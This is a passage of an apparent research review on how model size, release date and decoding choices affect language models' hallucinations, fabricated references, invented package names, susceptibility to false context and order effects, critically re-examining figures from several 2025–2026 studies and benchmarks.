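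In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The gain was 7 points at the easiest level, where small models already did well. It was 30 points at the fourth level and only 2 at the most obscure.

Li's method favors scale somewhat. Li used six reference models of increasing size to set each question's level, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The score also gives zero to both a wrong answer and an "I don't know", so it measures how much a model knows rather than how often it answers falsely. The rate of false answers depended heavily on the kind of fact. It reached 37% to 47% on questions about founding years, where any four-digit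 number looks plausible, but was below 1% on questions about capitals.

Newer models did not recall noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size. Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Better training has improved small models' reasoning without greatly improving their recall of obscure facts. In mixture-of-experts models, recall correlated more closely with total parameters than with active ones.

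Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured invented facts more directly by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Under this formula, having ten times as many parameters helps as much as having roughly 1,600 times as many scholarly works on the topic. The formula explains 60% of the variance, so training differences and chance also matter a great deal.

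The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the largest model in the fit, which has 405 billion parameters. Comparing only these two topics also makes the problem look more general than it was. Each score rests on at most ten references, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.85 across all 24 topics, with almost no correlation between quality and the number of works.

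Fabrication became rarer as model size increased. The checking software could not verify 42% of the references from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 18% at 70 billion and 13% at 405 billion. When people checked unverified references, nearly all were fake. The smallest Llama model often had nothing to recall. Eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

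Small increases in size may have no visible effect. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports results for three Phi-3 models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of false answers fell from 65% to 58% to 54% on one set of questions, but went from 49% to 46% to 50% on another. Li's slope predicts a gain of only about 8 points over that range, which differences between test sets could easily hide.

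### Impossible requests and invented names

A model can also fail by going along with a request that has no valid answer. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests, nearly all of them impossible to satisfy as written. Some are mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others refer to something that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as a package called "express-fastrouter" on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it relies on something that doesn't exist or can't be true, but not if it only has an ordinary bug in code built on real components.

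| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent names | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the groups differ in age as well as size. Comparing models within one family avoids most of that problem. Gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B share a training recipe, and hallucination fell from 30% in the smaller model to 26% in the larger on theoretical impossibilities, but rose from 79% to 80% on plausible names. The larger model has 5.6 times the total parameters but only 1.4 times the active ones, so this pair is a weak test of the effect of more computation per token. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a dense model, hallucination fell much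 more, from 69% of all the impossible requests at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

The two kinds of request probably differ because they call for different knowledge. A single principle, such as the limit on exact counting with fixed memory, rules out many requests. Textbooks and lecture notes repeat it, and a model that has learned it can apply it to a request that was not in its training text. No such principle shows that the package "express-fastrouter" doesn't exist. The name follows the pattern of real package names, and training text is unlikely to mention that nobody has published it. A larger model may have learned more real package names, but an unfamiliar name could still belong to a package it never learned. To refuse correctly, a model must either have learned nearly every real package name or treat unfamiliar names as a warning.

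The results for misspellings fit this explanation. Models accepted a misspelled version of a real package name only 14% of the time, because they could compare it with a name they knew. They accepted correctly spelled but fictional npm packages 94% of the time. Accepting fictional names is a security risk because an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

The exception was MiniMax-M3, a 428-billion-parameter model that hallucinated on only 31% of the plausible names, though it also used up its output limit before answering 28 of the study's 361 prompts. Size alone doesn't explain its success, since the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 made up details for every nonexistent npm package and Rust crate. Overall, the models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 matched requests that could be satisfied, so they were not refusing indiscriminately.

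### Wrong answers when the right one was available

Some errors occur even though the model gives the right answer a substantial probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at the first token of each answer to 3,000 short trivia questions. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. They called a wrong final answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

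In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the cathedral's accepted names a combined probability of 0.50, divided among "Saint", "St" and a few other beginnings. The most probable single token was "Mos", with 0.31, so greedy decoding chose it and started a wrong answer.

Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of errors across nine instruction-tuned models, and the share rose with model size in both families tested. The table shows the smallest and largest models in each family.

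| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Other errors | Commitment failures as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 453 | 2,298 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 | 1,131 | 41% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 2,158 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 879 | 47% |

Total errors fell because other kinds of error fell by more than half. Commitment failures rose, but so did the number of questions on which they were possible, since a larger model more often gives the right answer a meaningful probability. The counts reported by Yeom and colleagues suggest that the failure rate on those questions fell, contrary to their conclusion that larger models fail more often on what they know. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, 840 of the 883 correct answers also reached the 0.2 threshold. If nearly all correct answers did so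 in the other models too, the chance of failing once the right answer was available fell from about 65% to 42% between the two Qwen models, and from 48% to 37% between the two Llama models.

It is also unclear how many of these failures involve knowledge of the answer. In about 80% of them, the model's first token was acceptable but the rest of the answer was wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" might have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". Some of these answers could also be correct forms missing from the list of accepted answers. The clearer cases, in which the first token belonged to a different answer, rose from about 3% of errors in the smallest models to 6% in the largest Qwen model and 10% in the largest Llama model.

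The study's evidence about confidence is stronger. In the clearer cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama ones. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at every size. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make large models more confident in these wrong answers, so their probabilities are less useful for detecting errors.

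### How one false statement leads to another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models are less reliable because their false statements more readily lead to further ones. The analysis compares a model M with a stronger model O at each step of a response. For every token x that M might write next,

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

This is positive when M considers the token more likely than O does. Averaging δ with M's own probabilities as weights gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average of δ² splits exactly into two parts:

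average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

Chakrabarti calls the average of δ the bias and its variance the risk. Bias measures how far M is from O overall. Risk measures how much their disagreement depends on which token M picks.

Suppose M is about to write a year and gives 1912 and 1921 a probability of 0.5 each. The table compares two stronger models that M might be measured against.

| | M | O₁ | O₂ |
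|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1912 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of 1921 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of other years | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bias of M | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Risk of M | | 0 | 1.21 |

Under O₁, both of M's candidates are equally doubtful, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Under O₂, 1912 is much more likely than the other candidate, so M is choosing at random between a good answer and a bad one. M's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those probabilities can measure the risk.

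O, which was Qwen3-32B in the main measurement, is a larger language model and can be wrong, so neither quantity is an error rate. Both risk and squared bias shrank as M grew, but risk shrank more slowly, so its share of the average δ² rose from 31% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% for one with 14 billion.

The next experiment tracked what happens around a false statement. Models wrote long answers, and a Claude model with web search judged whether each claim was supported. At the first unsupported claim, M's uncertainty, bias and risk all jumped. M's uncertainty then halved within one token, while its disagreement with O took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once the false words are in the context, M can continue fluently from them, although O still assigns the continuation a low probability.

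An unsupported claim also made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, an effect called snowballing. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model was still less likely to make an unsupported claim in either situation. The rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%, and the rate after an unsupported claim, calculated by multiplying these rates by the ratios, fell from about 80% to about 50%.

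The ratio rose partly because of arithmetic, since a rate of 74% can't grow by a factor of more than 1.35. But the odds ratio for neighboring errors, which has no such limit, also rose from about 1.4 to 2.4. Some of the link between neighboring errors may come from neighboring claims being about the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti partly controlled for difficulty by using only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

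### Changing the choice of tokens after an error

To test whether risk causes the later errors, Chakrabarti changed the probabilities from which the model picked its tokens:

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)).

Here μ is the average of δ before the intervention. The squared term takes probability away from tokens whose δ is far from μ, and λ sets how strongly. At each step, ν is chosen to keep the average of δ at μ. The intervention therefore reduces the variance of δ without changing its average, and it applies only where the two models disagree by more than a threshold.

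After the first unsupported claim, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. The reduction was statistically significant for all six models, from three families. Applying the change only between an unsupported claim and the next claim still prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The responses stayed about the same length, so the models weren't avoiding errors by saying less.

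The model's parameters never changed, so these results show that the choice of tokens can strongly affect how many false statements follow an error. They don't show that the model could have avoided those statements by itself, because the method queries a stronger model at every step and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. The reported reductions are also the best of several settings. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a control could achieve, not as a method ready for use.

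### Does reliability really scale inversely?

The claim in the paper's title is based mainly on how quickly errors increase within a response. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The last two columns are approximate because the starting rate and the relative rise come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at start | Relative rise by end | Unsupported claims at end | Rise in points |
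|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

Unsupported claims increase from the start of a response to the end by 153% in the 32-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 1.7-billion one. But the larger model still makes fewer of them at the end of its responses than the smaller one makes at the start. Measured in points, the rise is largest at 4 billion parameters and smaller in the two largest models. Overall reliability on this test improved with every increase in size.

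The 39-fold growth in degradation that the paper reports comes from FActScore, a test that asks for biographies. The share of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% in relative terms at 1.7 billion parameters and by 229.6% at 32 billion. The smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its share could rise by at most 11%.

Other figures in the paper are better grounds for caution, because increasing model size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters brought no improvement on either of two tests. On FActScore, the overall share of unsupported claims fell from 87% at 1.7 billion parameters to 33% at 14 billion, but was 35% at 32 billion. On WildHallucinations, whose questions cover subjects from real chatbot conversations, the shares at those sizes were 73%, 58% and 63%. The web-search judge may also have marked some true but obscure claims as unsupported, and no human check of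 its labels has established how often this happened.

### False material in the context

Models can also go wrong when they are given a false statement. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 questions about science and programming. Each question came with either true background material or a version containing one error, and neither version revealed the answer. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average with the version containing the error, and *PHRBench* reports that larger models lost more accuracy.

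Accuracy can fall further when it starts higher, so the table also gives each drop as a share of the starting accuracy. The last column is the share of responses that identified and corrected the false material.

| Model | Accuracy, true context | Accuracy, false context | Drop in points | Relative drop | Corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% | 8% |
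| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15% | 19% |

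Higher starting accuracy accounts for the whole trend in Qwen2.5, where the relative drop is flat, but not for the trend in Qwen3 or Llama 3.1. Guessing may explain some of the remaining trend, because a weak model that gets many of its correct answers by luck can still get them when the context contains false material.

Using true background as the baseline can also overstate how much false background harms larger models. A larger model that makes better use of true background will lose more accuracy when that background is replaced, even if the false version does it no extra harm. The Qwen3 models' responses suggest something like this. From 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, the drop in accuracy grew, but the share of responses that accepted the false background fell from 47% to 33%. A test with no background would separate the benefit of true background from the harm of false background.

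An earlier study, *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024), used that kind of baseline and found the opposite trend. It added a false hint, such as "the correct answer is A", to multiple-choice questions from nine benchmarks, and compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families. The larger model lost a smaller share of its original accuracy in every family.

Larger models might have resisted false hints by ignoring anything added to the prompt, so Samsami and colleagues ran two checks. When the hint was true, all the models scored nearly 100%. When told to choose a wrong answer on purpose, the larger model did so more often in every family except Gemma. The larger models were therefore using the prompt and still rejecting more of the false hints.

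Both studies tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the disagreement must come from the tests, which used different baselines and different false material. A bare hint contradicts an answer that the model can work out. The *PHRBench* material changes a rule or condition that the model may need to solve the problem, and a model that follows the reasoning more closely may be more affected by a false step. Together, the results suggest that size helps a model more against false conclusions than against false premises.

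Neither result measures faithfulness to a supplied document, where overriding a false statement would itself be an error.

### Visual questions on which scaling stops helping

Models that read images can give answers that the image doesn't support. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 such models from the QwenVL and InternVL families on multiple-choice questions about detailed images. They varied both the size of the language model, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the size of the images. Their formula has the same form as Chinchilla's, with the share of wrong answers in place of loss and R, the number of tokens that represent the image, in place of training data:

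error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β.

N counts only the language model's parameters. Unlike the floor in a loss curve, e∞ is an error rate.

The estimated floor was close to zero for most combinations of scene and skill that involved reading text or identifying objects, but it was 0.78 for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images. The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in the floors, and the type of scene explained 8%. Each fit used only a few model sizes per series, so the individual floors are uncertain, as they are for loss.

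Zhao and colleagues also tracked each question across every model and image size in a series. In 30.7% of these cases, average accuracy stayed below 20%. In this group, the probability of the correct option rose by only 0.014 from the smallest to the largest configuration, compared with 0.239 for questions of intermediate difficulty.

They describe the group as questions that stay wrong at every size, which goes too far. Some InternVL series have six model sizes, and a question that only the largest model answered correctly would average 17% and fall into the same group. A question with a mistake in its answer key would also stay there regardless of model size. The small average gain does suggest that a slightly larger model would not solve most of these questions. The average also hides increases and decreases, since the probability of the correct option rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of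 these cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%.

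## How released models have changed over time

The sizes of many closed models are not public, so researchers often compare models by release date instead. Giving the same test to older and newer releases shows whether a failure is disappearing from the models people use, but not whether added size is the reason.

### Re-running 50 published findings

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) used 20 newer models to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. Eight developers released these models between July 2024 and September 2026. They include small and large models, and both open and closed ones.

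For each finding, the researchers measured a relative effect size, e, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. Suppose a paper reported that moving a fact to the middle of a prompt lowered accuracy by 20 points. If e is calculated as a simple ratio, a newer model that loses 10 points has e = 0.5, and one that loses 2 points has e = 0.1.

Queen and Zou then fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They called a finding expired if the line's value on September 30, 2026 was 0.2 or less. For example, a straight line that started at 0.8 at the beginning of July 2024 and fell by 0.025 a month would reach 0.2 after two years and about 0.13 by September 30, 2026, so the finding would have expired.

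| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Missing facts in the middle of long contexts, inventing citations, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Inventing package names, hallucinating about niche subjects |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favoring a model's own output when judging, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

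The verdict describes the trend across models, so a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some of them. The threshold is also relative to the original effect. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT gave them were fake. That finding could expire with 11% of citations, one fifth of the original rate, still fake. The best models now have much lower rates. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, and in a commentary on their work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the leading models as at or near zero.

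Invented package names have been harder to eliminate, which agrees with Dasu and colleagues' finding that recent large models still accept most fictional names that sound plausible.

The long-context finding that Liu, Lin and colleagues made famous in 2023 no longer holds, but it covers only one kind of order-sensitivity. Paruchuri and colleagues' audit in May 2026 still found many cases where moving the answer options changed a model's answer. In April 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed results for 27 models on another test of position bias. The best of them still had a flip rate of 19.8%, though part of that may be noise.

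Some findings could have faded because the original result was a fluke. The trend line helps distinguish flukes from real improvements, since a fluke should be weak in every later model, while a real improvement should grow with release date. A more serious limitation is that all 50 findings were widely cited. Developers can train models to avoid well-known failures, so obscure ones may be disappearing more slowly.

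Published research often describes models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models and found that the median model had been out for 474 days (15.6 months) when the evaluation appeared. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. As an example, Turner cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

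### Document position in newer models

In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) examined why studies of document order disagree. They repeated earlier experiments using newer models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They also drew many smaller samples of a test collection's topics (its questions or information needs) to see how much the results depended on the sample. Small topic sets could hide or exaggerate the effect of order.

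Two small studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about whether it does better with the relevant document first or in the middle. Suppose a model answers 12% of questions correctly only when the document comes first and another 8% only when it is in the middle, so the true advantage of coming first is 4 points. With 50 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 6.3 points, and the measured advantage could easily fall anywhere from −8 to +16 points. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to between about 1 and 7 points.

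Gabín and colleagues also replaced the usual artificial setup, in which the researcher chooses where to put the relevant document, with a search system that might rank it low or miss it. In this setup, the effects of document order and the number of documents depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model. They re-examined a recent industry study too, and linked discrepancies in its results to its small number of topics and its use of language models as judges. Document order may therefore still harm results in a particular retrieval system, even though the earlier finding about the middle of the context no longer holds.

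Extra documents can also cause errors whatever their order. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of question answering on long documents with visual evidence, compared models' accuracy when they received only the pages with the evidence and when they received the top three pages from a search. When those three included every page needed, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the evidence pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9, and in 87% of these Gemini errors the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The Gemini models date from 2025, so the comparison can't separate differences between developers from differences between generations.

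### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

For factual errors, one of the most widely quoted tests comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no documents or search tools, and their instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorted the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Three scores follow from these counts:

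accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In this hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
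| Model A | 80 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 64 |
| Model B | 20 | 24 | 56 | 20% | 30% | −4 |

Model A has a much higher hallucination rate than Model B, yet it is more accurate and makes fewer false statements. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which number 20 for Model A, probably the hardest ones, and 80 for Model B. It helps judge whether a model recognizes gaps in its knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often users get false answers.

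The index has a different weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The best scores rose quickly on the original version of the test. The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with the scores that Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 and in September.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
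|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| April 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The hallucination rate alone gives a misleading picture of this progress, because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025, which means it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 in September 2026, so it answered about 24% wrongly, a drop of more than a third. But its hallucination rate was higher, at about 73%.

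In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test. The new version removes public questions and those that had become too easy, adds new ones and corrects others (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on it, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

In Artificial Analysis' early November results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The remaining shares for two of these models are marked "about" in the table because they were calculated from rounded scores using the formulas.

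| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partially correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Index | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Carbon here, but it also gives about four times as many false answers. Carbon declines to answer much more often. After the November releases, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

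### Does size put the models in order?

Among the open models that Jackson and colleagues tested, larger ones clearly tended to answer more questions correctly. Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy in 2025. Elon Musk has said it has 3 trillion parameters, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size may have helped.

The following table gives hallucination rates for five open models on the original version of the test. The three lowest rates come from the September 2026 list. The other two come from arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post that took them from the Artificial Analysis website. The sizes listed for the three smallest models come from their names.

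| Model | Total parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | 1% |
| G9v3-3B | 3 billion | 12% |
| G9v3-39A5B | 39 billion | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% |

The steady rise in hallucination with size that these figures seem to show does not hold for some other models. Three of the models are in the table because they had the lowest rates of all, and the blog post chose DeepSeek V4 Pro as an extreme case. Jackson and colleagues found a low rate in Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and a high one in gpt-oss-120b, which is less than a third of its size. Across all the open models in their study, larger ones did not consistently have lower rates, and parameter count did not predict the index well.

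A model can also get a very low rate of wrong answers by declining almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it didn't get right, but a model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably declined to answer most of them. It therefore rarely gives false information, but it isn't very informative.

The blog post argues that huge models never learned to say "I don't know" because of their size. Its main comparison, between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, can't establish this because the models come from different companies with different training methods. They are also closer in size than they appear, with 49 billion and about 40 billion active parameters. Differences between developers can outweigh size on general ability too. In August 2026, Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored only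 one point below both GLM-5.2 and a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model that is nearly always right can still be unreliable on a task that requires many correct answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that might rename things, reorder clauses or change an image's layout. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time on a single attempt.

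The researchers ran every question six times per model, without tools. If a model answers a question correctly in c of the six runs, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct runs. This chance is 1 if all six runs were correct, 1/3 if five were and 1/15 if four were. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, which is the chance that all 16 drawn runs are correct. One mistake in a family's 24 runs therefore cuts its score from 1 to 1/3.

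The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs had to be correct. The table compares three pairs of older and newer releases, using the same reasoning setting within each pair.

| Model | Single run | Four runs of one question | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
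| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 75.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |

The newer model is more consistent in every pair. The strict measure also makes small differences look large. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by 1 point on single runs but by 9 on whole families.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks, since the best models solve nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. That test is generous, because one correct answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest instead that its remaining failures are mostly fixed weaknesses on particular questions, not random slips. Allowing it four attempts at each question instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%,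 so when it missed a question once, it nearly always missed it on all four attempts. About 12 consistently missed questions out of 544 would account for these scores. If each were in a different family, 91% of families would still have perfect scores, close to the 92.4% that Kelly and colleagues measured.

Weaker models are less predictable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 83.6% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts, but only 52.6% correctly in all four. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in accuracy came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it answered correctly in only some runs.

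These figures don't measure how often reordering clauses changes a model's answer. Kelly and colleagues don't report the effect of reordering separately, and some variants are harder than the original or have a different correct answer. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors.

The questions also aren't typical of everyday use. The researchers kept only those that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so scores are lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Most of the remaining failures involve images. A language model that classified the errors attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects, which are also grounding failures. In another 8%, models gave the usual answer to a familiar puzzle despite a changed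 detail, or accepted a false premise.

The models' commercial tiers are only a rough guide to the effect of size, since a tier does not specify a parameter count. More expensive tiers usually did better, but Gemini 4 Neon, Google's middle tier, scored 85.8% on whole families, while the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, below the 67.6% of the lower-tier Sonnet 5.5. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would narrow the gap between the two Claude models but not close it. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons.

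### Release date and size

A model's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit of investment decisions three times over 13 months, with models from five providers. A model called by the same identifier a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The audit tested for bias toward startup founders, not order-sensitivity or factual errors, but it means that a study of a hosted model may not describe the model now available under that name.

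Added parameters are only one possible reason a newer release does better. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, which lowers its hallucination rate without giving it new knowledge. A chatbot that by default looks up references before citing them should also invent fewer, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. AA-Omniscience and *Humanity's First Exam* don't allow tools, so tools can't explain the gains on those tests, but changes in training and reasoning can.

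The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 28 points between November 2025 and September 2026. Li found that factual recall improved by an average of 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, if size were the only cause, models would have to be about 56 times larger. At the 30 points Li found for facts of intermediate obscurity, they would have to be about 9 times larger. Nobody outside the companies can check how much the models actually grew.

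The amount of reasoning can reverse a comparison between releases. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points above GPT-6 Astra on whole families in *Humanity's First Exam*. At the low setting, it scored 74.3%, while the older model scored 80.9%. The margins of error overlap at the low setting, but the newer model clearly depends more on the setting, since it lost 18 points when Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning, compared with 2.5 points for its predecessor.

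## Changing how a fixed model handles order

Unlike comparisons between releases, experiments that keep a model's parameters fixed can isolate the effect of inference design. Several changes at inference reduce order effects, and two methods remove them completely for material that the user marks as unordered.

### Averaging over orders

One remedy is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and combine the results. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Without position bias, it would give Canberra a probability of 0.4 and Sydney, Melbourne and Perth 0.2 each. But it triples the weight of whichever option comes first. The table shows the results of rotating the options so that each city appears once in every position.

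| Order of options | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Sydney |
| Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, Sydney | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Canberra |
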